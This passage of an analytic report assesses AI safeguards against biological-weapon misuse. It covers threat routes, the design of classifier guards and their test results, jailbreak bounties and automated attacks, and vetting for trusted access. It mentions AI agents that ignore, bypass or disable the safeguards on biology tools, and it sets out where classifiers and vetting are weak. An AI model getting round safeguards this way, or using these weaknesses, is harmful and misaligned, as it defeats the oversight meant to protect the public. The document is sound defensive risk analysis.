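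There is a good case for some secrecy, because describing an unfixed weakness could help someone use it. Anthropic gives that reason in its *Sabotage Risk Report*, a companion document on a different risk, where it also withheld some commercially sensitive text. It promised to show the withheld text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluation organisation METR has since read withheld passages and drew on five of them in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. But that review was about AI systems doing research and development, so it offers no assurance about the biological variant.

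Anthropic's smaller redactions also matter. It says most jailbreaks it has found seem to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially, but it bases this on limited testing and withheld some of the detail. It also withheld part of its account of how it vets people for exemptions. An outside reviewer can see that Anthropic relies on both this loss of capability and the vetting, but can't check how strong either is.

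The seventh variant is best drawn as an extra line with no name and no credited barriers. This shows that any total calculated from the other lines leaves out an unknown amount.

### Which actors matter on which lines

How easy or useful a line is can depend on who follows it. The novice is the person in the hazard's description, who has only basic technical training. A trained scientist has worked in a relevant field and acts alone or in a small group. A state programme has specialists, laboratories and government support. The ratings below are judgments about how much attention each combination of line and actor deserves, not estimates of how often it occurs.

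| Threat line | Novice | Trained scientist | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | High: the easiest thing to try | Low: likely to expect a refusal | Low: would reveal its interest |
| Jailbreak | High: needs help at many steps | High: can spot errors in the answers | Medium: has other options |
| Harmless-looking questions | Low: may not know what to ask | High: such questions are normal at work | Medium: has the skill but needs less help |
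| Trusted access | Low, unless credentials leak | High: may qualify honestly | High: can offer a believable reason |
| Staff or contractors | Medium: some contract work needs little expertise | Medium: may be hired for expertise | High: can recruit an insider |
| Open weights | High: can use a copy someone else altered | High: no account or vetting | Medium: has easy access but needs less help |
| Theft of weights | Low, unless a thief shares the model | Low, unless a thief shares the model | High: has the resources to try |

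Anthropic expects novices to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so they mostly need a route that keeps working. A jailbreak that works only briefly should be of limited use to them.

A trained scientist may need much less. Mowshowitz argues that someone stuck on one or a few specific problems could gain a lot from a single conversation. Anthropic says it is unsure whether short interactions matter, and is less confident in its safeguards if they do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company has already blocked some scientists whose work could have supported weapons development.

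Safeguards built for novices may not work against scientists. According to a news report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its older models mostly at novices because it considered those models far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That reasoning no longer holds once a model is strong enough to help an expert.

State programmes fit this bowtie least well. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical programmes, and warns that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed up such programmes. But for known weapons, Anthropic presumes that well-resourced groups gain little because they could succeed anyway. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that making a task much easier still matters when a group could have managed it alone.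 His objection is reasonable, but the hazard on this bowtie is help for people with basic training, so a state seeking a new weapon falls outside it.

States still belong in the table, because how much credit a barrier deserves depends on the actor. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing from that claim. A reviewer could reasonably credit that security against a lone scientist but not against a state.

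### Agents that use biological design tools

All seven lines describe how a person gets access to a model, but models increasingly work with other software. An AI agent is a model that can plan a task and carry it out through other programs. Biological design tools are specialised programs, many of them AI models, that help scientists design or modify things such as proteins and genetic sequences. Using them often requires specialist knowledge and some programming.

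Agents may remove part of that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents could let less skilled people use advanced tools and could help experts design something worse than they could have managed before. It cites early tests in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools.

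This could reasonably have its own line, which would be the eighth. The Forum warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that tests of either one would miss. Some tools also have their own safeguards, so the line would have a different set of barriers. But recent experiments suggest that these safeguards are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. A safeguard that the agent can switch off does not qualify as a barrier, because it is not independent of the threat.

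Without those safeguards, the barriers are the same as before. A person who wants an agent's help still has to ask for it openly, use a jailbreak, hide the purpose, abuse special access or run a copy elsewhere. Agents with biological tools therefore change the existing lines. The hazard's description should also include the tools the model can operate, not the model alone.

The biggest change for hosted models is that the top event could happen within a single session, before a monitoring team has looked at anything, because one instruction may set off many connected steps. The Forum also notes that warning signs of misuse may be spread across calls to tools, code and data access instead of appearing in one question and answer. A guard that reads only the conversation would miss them, which is a new degradation factor for that guard.

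Agents also change the actor table. A novice who cannot run a design tool today might be able to with an agent's help, so the low rating for novices asking harmless-looking questions may not last. Agents also make open weights more worrying, because someone can connect an altered model to tools on a private computer, where no developer can see what it does.

If the company hosting a tool began running checks that an agent could not bypass, a reviewer should draw a separate line for attempts that need the tool, because they would face a barrier that other attempts do not. An agent that began harmful biological work without being asked would need a separate bowtie, because the top event requires someone to receive help with a weapon, and the barriers on these lines are mostly meant to detect people seeking that help.

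## Refusal training and classifiers

Anyone who asks a hosted model for help with a biological weapon has to get past two automatic safeguards. Refusal training may lead the model to decline, and a classifier guard may stop the exchange or pass it to a weaker model. These safeguards provide much of the protection against plain questions, jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions.

### How refusal training works

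Developers train the model to imitate example answers to requests, including refusals of questions about weapons. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and they reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, another AI model can do some of the comparing using written principles, and developers can also train on prompts that testers wrote to trick the model.

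A model with refusal training detects a dangerous request, decides to decline it and declines. It therefore has the three parts that an active barrier needs (detection, decision and action), although nobody can inspect them separately.

Refusal training changes how the model behaves but does not remove its knowledge. A jailbreak can still extract that knowledge, and anyone with the weights can undo the training. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that many publicly known universal jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most models that have no classifier guard.

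### How a classifier guard works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first guards of this kind. The researchers start with a constitution, here a written list of what to allow and what to block. The chemistry version lists explaining school chemistry as allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked. A model without safeguards writes example questions and answers for each topic. Software then creates more examples by translating and rewording these and by adding jailbreak attempts, and the researchers train the classifier on the result. To change what the guard blocks, they edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

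The 2025 guard used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the answer, and it could stop an answer partway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that checking the two separately left gaps. Their version checks each answer together with the message that led to it.

The final version of this guard protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose someone asks that model a dangerous question and it starts to answer.

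- Detect: a probe, which is a very cheap calculation on the model's own internal activity, scores the exchange as the model writes. It passes anything suspicious, about 5.5% of all traffic, to a separate classifier that reads the exchange more carefully.
- Decide: the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and compares the total with a threshold.
- Act: if the total is over the threshold, the system stops the answer. This happens to about 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000.

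OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only checks whether the topic is biology.

Claude Fable 5 has blocking classifiers too, and Anthropic added a second set that reroutes requests. According to the model's June system card, when one of these detects a risky biology request in Anthropic's apps, the request automatically goes to the latest Claude Opus model and the user is notified. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Automatic rerouting is off by default for API requests.

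Rerouting is a weaker barrier than blocking because the person still gets an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* similarly reports that Opus 5 is allowed to answer biology questions that Fable 5 would reroute because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those areas. But a model less dangerous than Fable 5 may still be able to help a novice. Anthropic has kept its strongest Opus models under extra protection since Opus 4 because it could not rule this out. A reviewer should therefore credit rerouting only together with the blocking classifiers on the model that receives the request.

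### What Anthropic's tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people money to break it. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone whose jailbreak got answers to all ten could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

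The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five. The researchers also believe that the best reports mostly exploited the automatic grading, so the scores may overstate how much real help people got.

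One reported attempt did seem to succeed fully, because a software error let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had detected the problem, so testing it alone would have missed the fault.

The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, probably because many participants had altered their questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the two classifiers together cut the success rate by a factor of 28.

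The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version for chemical weapons questions raised the share of traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts worked against refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% worked once the researchers added the guard. Those attempts came from a fixed collection, however, so the tests don't measure how well the guard works against a person who keeps adapting.

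Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the guard in further paid tests. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
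| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last version looks almost four times as robust as the first, but the evidence is weak because testers found only one vulnerability in it. At the first version's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The large fall in cost is much better established. It also matters for safety, because a company is less likely to cut back a safeguard that costs almost nothing to run.

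Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the normal detail. Nobody in the paid programme fully broke the two-stage version that lacked the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a bounty therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

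### The bug bounty and automated attacks

Anthropic also runs a continuing bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Approved testers sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the guard should block. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for partial ones. It says that an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Anthropic can train the guard on their attempts, and it runs a separate bounty before deploying a significant change to the guard.

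On the bowtie, the bounty is a degradation control. It helps Anthropic find and repair weaknesses in the safeguard, but does not itself stop anyone from getting help. It works only if the finder prefers the reward to keeping or selling the jailbreak. Anthropic therefore pays contractors to look for black markets and watches for signs that jailbreaks are worth more there than the bounty.

A bounty that turned up few jailbreaks was once reasonable evidence that they were hard to find, but it is now weaker evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that an automated system had attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as the bounties. The system's best result beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours,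 while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This helps Anthropic search for weaknesses faster than its human testers could. It also means that months of human testing had missed stronger attacks. Others can automate attacks too. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Results from outside testers

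The AI Security Institute, a government body, has a team that tries to jailbreak models, and it reports how long this takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart. Davies, who heads the team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the first model took about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public, and the second took over seven hours.

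The team had still broken every model it had tried. It needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted work by developers, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a new model is safer because it is more capable, or that a result for one developer's safeguards applies to another's.

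A more recent result points the same way. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the lab's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The test did not cover biology, where the safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a July test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. An attacker who fails against one model can try another that is cheaper to break, so strong safeguards protect one company's model but may only redirect the attacker.

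*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test by the technology company Cisco that seems to contradict part of this. According to the report, researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, success rates reached 88% and no model resisted completely. But a model can do badly on Cisco's measure and well on FAR.AI's, because getting some information in a short conversation is closer to the model answering one harmful question than to sustained actionable help.

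### Anthropic's argument about sustained help

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. To justify its safeguards, the company therefore has to explain why imperfect ones are enough.

The case for refusal training and classifiers assumes that a novice will need help for weeks or months. That novice needs a jailbreak that works on most questions in the field and leaves the answers accurate and detailed, which Anthropic calls a highly effective universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that soon stops working or makes the model noticeably worse should be of little use.

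Some evidence suggests that bypasses make models less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions using two kinds of bypass. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong, would get little reliable help from the model with the second bypass. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can find bypasses that reduce performance less, and the researchers expect them to.

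Partial success should also matter less over a long project. The best participant in the 2025 test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a project needed ten such answers and each attempt had an independent 60% chance, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6% (0.6^10). Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative, to suggest that the guard could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. The assumption of independence is doubtful because a better jailbreak improves every answer at once. A person can also look elsewhere for the missing answers.

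### How often jailbreaks are available

Anthropic estimated in its May 2025 safeguards report that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It expected to notice if they became much more common, and to take costly measures if necessary.

That estimate is less reassuring if the person can wait. If a jailbreak were available on one day in ten, at random, someone who checked daily would have a 52% chance of finding one within a week (1 − 0.9^7). If it were available on one day in five, the chance would be 79%. That person could then ask dozens of questions in a day. Gaps in availability mainly hinder someone who can't tell in advance what to ask, such as a novice whose experiment has just failed. They do much less to stop someone who can save up questions or give an agent one long task.

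By February 2026, the record was better than the estimate. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded guard since May 2025. It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if an ordinary internet search would readily find it, so its searches should have found most of them. Its contractors had also found none in private forums, but Anthropic admits that this is weaker evidence because they may not have gained access to the right forums.

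Bounty participants and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest. The fixes took longer than it had hoped, and it said it was working to speed them up. Repair time matters because someone else may find the same weakness before Anthropic fixes it. To judge the exposure, a reviewer therefore needs to know how long each jailbreak worked as well as how many there were, but Anthropic's public account doesn't include those times.

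The argument also assumes that short interactions give little help, which Anthropic admits is uncertain. For example, someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. Anthropic still expects that people who have months to work would gain far more from repeated help.

The assumption is reasonable for a novice working through a chatbot, but it is weaker for a trained scientist or anyone with a capable agent. A reviewer should therefore give brief jailbreaks more weight now than Anthropic did in May 2025.

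### False alarms

A guard raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless request. On the tank, too many alarms tire the operator, who then misses the real one. Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, but false alarms annoy customers and slow legitimate research, which pressures the developer to loosen the guard or exempt people from it. False alarms therefore belong on the guard's side branch as a degradation factor.

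Most of the exchanges that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless, because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a classifier screens ten million exchanges, ten of which are dangerous, and blocks 5,000 (0.05%). Even if it catches all ten, 4,990 of the 5,000 blocks are false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately accepted far more false alarms than this when it launched Fable 5 in June. Its account of the model's cybersecurity classifiers describes a "safety margin" of requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject, including everyday questions about symptoms and test results.

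The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that fallback, across all the topics that trigger it, left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. The affected sessions were concentrated among people who work on those topics. Anthropic had expected biology users to be frustrated, and said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

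Narrowing a filter does not necessarily weaken the barrier, since most of what Anthropic stopped blocking was probably harmless. But the wide margin was also the best protection against harmless-looking questions, which by definition fall close to the boundary. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. A reviewer should ask for both versions to be tested on the same harmful and harmless-looking questions, because the 85% measures only the benefit of the change.

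### Which lines the two barriers protect

Refusal training is effective against plain questions but not against jailbreaks, since 86% of the attempts in the 2025 automated test got past it. It is also hard to audit from outside, because a tester who gets no answer may not know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the response. Testing the refusals separately therefore requires the developer's help.

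A classifier guard meets the effectiveness test better than refusal training does. It can stop an answer partway through, and it has withstood many hours of attempts by skilled people to get past it. It is also easier to audit, because testers can count what it blocks and what it misses. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that the guard blocks the same content on each.

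Independence is harder to establish because Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models, and the probe reads the internal activity of the model it protects. Both may therefore share some of that model's blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier make less similar errors than two separate classifiers do. This is a good reason to combine them, but they count as one barrier because they feed a single decision. The blocking and rerouting classifiers on Fable 5 should also count as one barrier unless Anthropic shows that the same attack would not defeat both.

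| Threat line | Refusal training | Classifier guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Credit: the purpose is obvious | Credit: much harder attacks usually fail |
| Jailbreak | No credit: most test attempts get past it | Credit, but experts can break it |
| Harmless-looking questions | No credit: each question seems acceptable | Some credit, where it covers the whole topic |
| Abuse of trusted access | Little credit: the work may look legitimate | No credit for users with an exemption |
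| Staff or contractors | Depends on the version of the model | Credit only on systems where it runs |
| Fine-tuning of open weights | No credit: anyone can train it away | No credit: the developer's guard is absent |
| Theft of weights | No credit: the thief can train it away | No credit: the thief can leave it behind |

The entry for staff and contractors describes a practical risk, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic left the filters off its contractor chats for eleven months.

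Plain questions are the only line where refusal training and the classifier both earn clear credit. Even there, a reviewer should not simply multiply their failure rates, because the classifier may miss the same dangerous requests that the model misses. It is safer to test the two together on openly harmful questions and use the combined result. Most published figures come from jailbreak attempts instead, and converting them to a PFD requires further assumptions about who attacks and how often.

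## Access tiers and identity checks

A safeguard that blocks most of virology also blocks vaccine developers, who have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier given only the request often can't distinguish such work from preparation for an attack, because the requests may be identical. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also consider who is making the request.

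### How the tiers work

Both companies offer trusted access. Most people get a general model with strict safeguards, and each company relaxes some of those safeguards for users it has vetted.

Anthropic's two tiers, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Life scientists apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. As recently as August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company was still setting up a Mythos programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus-class models.

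OpenAI instead built a specialised family of models, GPT-Rosalind. Its first customers in April included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). GPT-Rosalind now has two levels of access, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* calls Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a separate programme for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models in biology.

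| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals at vetted organisations | For earlier exemptions: the organisation's legitimacy, security and planned use | For Mythos, Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI: biology access to general models | Vetted organisations with a biology research purpose | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and purpose | The customer oversees access and reports misuse |
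| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | The organisation, its research and its intended use | Stricter than for Research |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Research | Approved organisations; GPT-6 for a limited set of them | As for Discovery, but OpenAI requires separate approval | Less strict than for Discovery |

To get GPT-Rosalind for an organisation, someone with authority to represent it applies, verifies the organisation and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms. The organisation then gives each approved user access to the model, because joining its workspace does not grant access by itself.

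OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, adds a government ID check for the applicant. The form also requires the organisation to show that its research has a clear public benefit, and to have controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and a rule that only people with an approved need get access.

Anthropic has published less about its checks. In May 2025, it said it vetted users by hand for organisational legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. In November 2025, it added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the risk of harm. Both descriptions predate the Life Sciences Verification Program, which may have stricter checks.

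Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days, which would cover only part of a weapons project that takes months, so monitoring could miss a slow pattern unless the company keeps flagged exchanges for longer. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, presumably because Research customers have passed a further review. People with the more capable model therefore get less monitoring, which is reasonable only if the review can detect bad intentions.

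### What "know your customer" covers

Banks must "know their customers" before opening accounts, and the phrase is now used in AI too. In AI, it covers verifying a user's identity, establishing that they have a legitimate purpose, and keeping banned users from returning. A developer can do one of these well without doing the others well.

Identity checks can stop an outsider who poses as an approved scientist, so they belong mainly on the line for abuse of trusted access. They do not stop someone who openly asks for weapons help under their real name.

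Anthropic has begun to check the identity of some ordinary users as well. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported in June that, depending on the method, the company can store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. Users may see an identity check when they try to use certain capabilities or when Anthropic is checking the integrity of its platform, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. The revised privacy policy covers consumer accounts, while business customers and developers have separate terms.

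In June, the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, and Techzine reports that the company therefore had to withdraw both models from everyone.

Establishing a legitimate purpose means asking why someone needs help with dangerous-looking biology. This is the only part of a know-your-customer check that addresses intentions, and it does so indirectly, through the person's job and institution. It can stop applicants for trusted access who have no scientific reason to apply. It also supports the barrier against harmless-looking questions, because a developer that can recognise legitimate researchers can block a whole topic for everyone else.

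Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, limit, suspend or terminate users it suspects of a violation. Terminating an account does little if the user can open a new one in five minutes. Requiring proof of identity ties the ban to a person instead of an email address. This helps against plain questions, jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions, particularly from novices who need to keep returning for weeks. It does not stop misuse during the first session, before anyone has noticed a problem.

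These checks do not affect someone who runs open or stolen weights on a private computer. They also do not cover staff and contractors who use internal systems, where protection depends on how well the developer and its suppliers vet their workers.

### Who had exemptions in February 2026

A developer may have to trust thousands of people with exemptions from its safeguards. According to Anthropic, in February one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifier guard, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. If the company used all of its exemptions, its staff made up roughly 95% of the exempt users outside government, and the quality of Anthropic's vetting depended heavily on how that company managed its employees.

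Government users were in addition to these, with no fixed limit on their number. Claude Gov, a version for people with US security clearances, runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud services. Anthropic is willing to provide it without the guard to as many authorised users as it has capacity for, in effect relying on the government's vetting instead of its own. It notes that millions of people hold such clearances. They cannot use Claude Gov from home, however, because the networks are isolated and users have to connect from places that meet government security standards.

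Anthropic used to grant exemptions to entire organisations. Since 19 November 2025, it has granted them to individual employees at large organisations, and only to those who demonstrably need them. It still reviews the whole organisation's security.

Some invented numbers show why this is an improvement. Suppose each exempt user has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing a password or key to an outsider. With 10,000 exempt users, thieves would get about ten sets of credentials a year. With 500, they would get about one every two years. Most thieves would have no interest in biology, but any stolen set could be used to bypass the guard.

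The change protects much less against insiders. Employees who need an exemption for their work are also the most likely to have the skills to misuse it. Showing that a job requires access is very weak evidence of how the person intends to use it.

### Where vetting can fail

A working scientist with harmful aims is the hardest case for vetting, because the person's name, employer and research are all genuine. Such a scientist would pass any check of identity and affiliation, and would have a good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens. The 2001 biological attack by letter, which killed five people, is a likely precedent. The US Department of Justice concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the letters, although a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the question.

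OpenAI tries to deal with insider threats through employers. Its terms for biology access to general models ask an organisation to declare that it has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. The organisation must also name someone to lead on insider threats and oversee use of the programme. These requirements are sensible, but the organisation makes the declaration by ticking boxes on a form. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval, and the assurance the declaration provides depends on how often it does so.

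The guard may still provide some protection against this scientist. The exemptions that Anthropic described in February removed the real-time guard's restrictions, whereas the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the safeguards without removing all of them. If the relaxed version still blocks requests that make sense only for a weapon, the guard deserves some credit even for approved users. A reviewer would need test results for that version before giving it any credit.

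An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to prove that it may use a model. A thief who copies the key gets its owner's access without being vetted, however carefully the developer vetted the owner.

Anthropic pays contractors to search the internet, including its hidden parts, for leaked keys, and especially for markets in keys from organisations with exemptions. This could catch a thief who sells a key, but probably not one who uses it quietly. OpenAI requires customers in its programme for general models to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. That may be quick enough to interrupt a novice who needs weeks of help. It is too slow against someone with an agent that can do a lot of connected work in one evening, and the 24 hours start only when the customer notices something wrong.

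A better protection is to make the key useless by itself. Claude Gov's isolated networks do this, because someone with a stolen password would still need to reach a government network from an approved location. Few university laboratories could work on isolated networks, but a developer could accept a customer's key only from that customer's network or registered devices.

Vetting works best against a false identity. A novice who invents a research institute has to get it through organisational verification, show an ID and describe a believable project. At OpenAI, someone who pretends to work for a real drug company also needs a verified owner or administrator at that company to complete the approval. A state programme would have a much easier time, since it can provide a real institute with genuine documents and scientists who have published for years.

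### The cost to researchers

Strict vetting matters because a developer that relaxes safeguards for the wrong person gives them much of what the safeguards were meant to withhold. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Axios reports that over 100 scientists from different countries, also concerned about biological misuse, want stricter rules on which sensitive biological data developers can use in training, although such rules would limit what a model learns rather than who can use it.

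Researchers object that the burden of this caution falls on them. When Fable 5 came out, AI researchers were quick to criticize its rerouting of questions about biology and chemistry, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Even with Anthropic's narrower filter, professional biologists still need trusted access to use the strongest model for their work.

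Some legitimate users may not qualify for restricted access. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reports that OpenAI initially offered the model only to business customers in the United States. OpenAI has since added a plan for academic laboratories, but only at American universities. The formal requirements also suit large institutions. A drug company already has a compliance department and someone responsible for insider threats, while a start-up with six employees may have neither. Customers in OpenAI's programme for general models must also agree to cover certain legal costs if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms, which is a bigger worry for a small company.

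The companies have partly answered the complaint about cost. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, along with credits of up to $50,000 for individual projects. OpenAI's academic plan includes free seats. But a free subscription does not help an excluded biologist much if the model declines professional biology questions. Faster vetting that is open to more people would be more useful.

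Developers can also reply that researchers don't always need the strongest model. Anthropic reports that on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A researcher with relaxed access to Opus would lose very little on that task. But the small gap also suggests a biosecurity problem, since Opus with relaxed safeguards may need vetting almost as strict as Mythos does.

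Biosecurity justifies vetting, but not every condition that developers attach. Strong account security protects against theft at an organisation of any size. Requiring elaborate governance is harder to defend if it shuts out a small laboratory whose leader knows every member, while a large company with the right paperwork gets thousands of exemptions. Developers could reduce this unfairness by offering small laboratories a secure system to work in, instead of expecting each to build its own.

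### When vetting counts as a barrier

Vetting for trusted access has the parts an active barrier needs. A reviewer examines the application, decides whether to approve it and can withhold access. On the threat line for abuse of trusted access, vetting deserves credit against novices and against outsiders with invented credentials, little credit against a qualified scientist, and none against someone with a working stolen key.

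A trusted access programme adds a route around the guard, even when the vetting is good, because approval relaxes the guard. Multiplying the failure rate of vetting by that of the guard therefore understates the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful scientist has a 1% chance of getting past the guard with an ordinary account and a 5% chance of winning approval for trusted access. If the scientist had to defeat both barriers, the chance of success would be 0.05%. But either route may be enough, and the chance that at least one works is about 6% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), roughly 120 times as high.

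Developers would need to measure figures like the 5% in that example. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found that evaluations of biological risk have mostly focused on the standard version of a model and have covered trusted access less consistently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, puts evaluating trusted access programmes first among its five priorities. This is sensible because a test of Fable's safeguards reveals almost nothing about what a Mythos user could do.

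A separate evaluation should cover the people as well as the model. Testers could apply with false documents, try to use a key from an unapproved location, and measure what the relaxed guard still blocks. Outside testers would be especially valuable. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic gave third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for several other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Only a small set of vetted organisations could use that model at the time, so the lack of a disclosed assessment directly concerned trusted access.

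Identity checks on ordinary accounts are only a degradation control on the threat lines for plain questions, jailbreaks and harmless-looking questions. The barrier on those lines is detecting misuse and closing the account, which fails if the user opens a new account under another name. Identity checks make that harder but don't detect misuse.

Trusted access is also a degradation control for the guard on ordinary accounts. False alarms create pressure to loosen the guard, and that pressure falls if vaccine researchers can use trusted access instead. The pressure will return if approval is slow or too many of them are refused.

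## Usage monitoring and closing accounts

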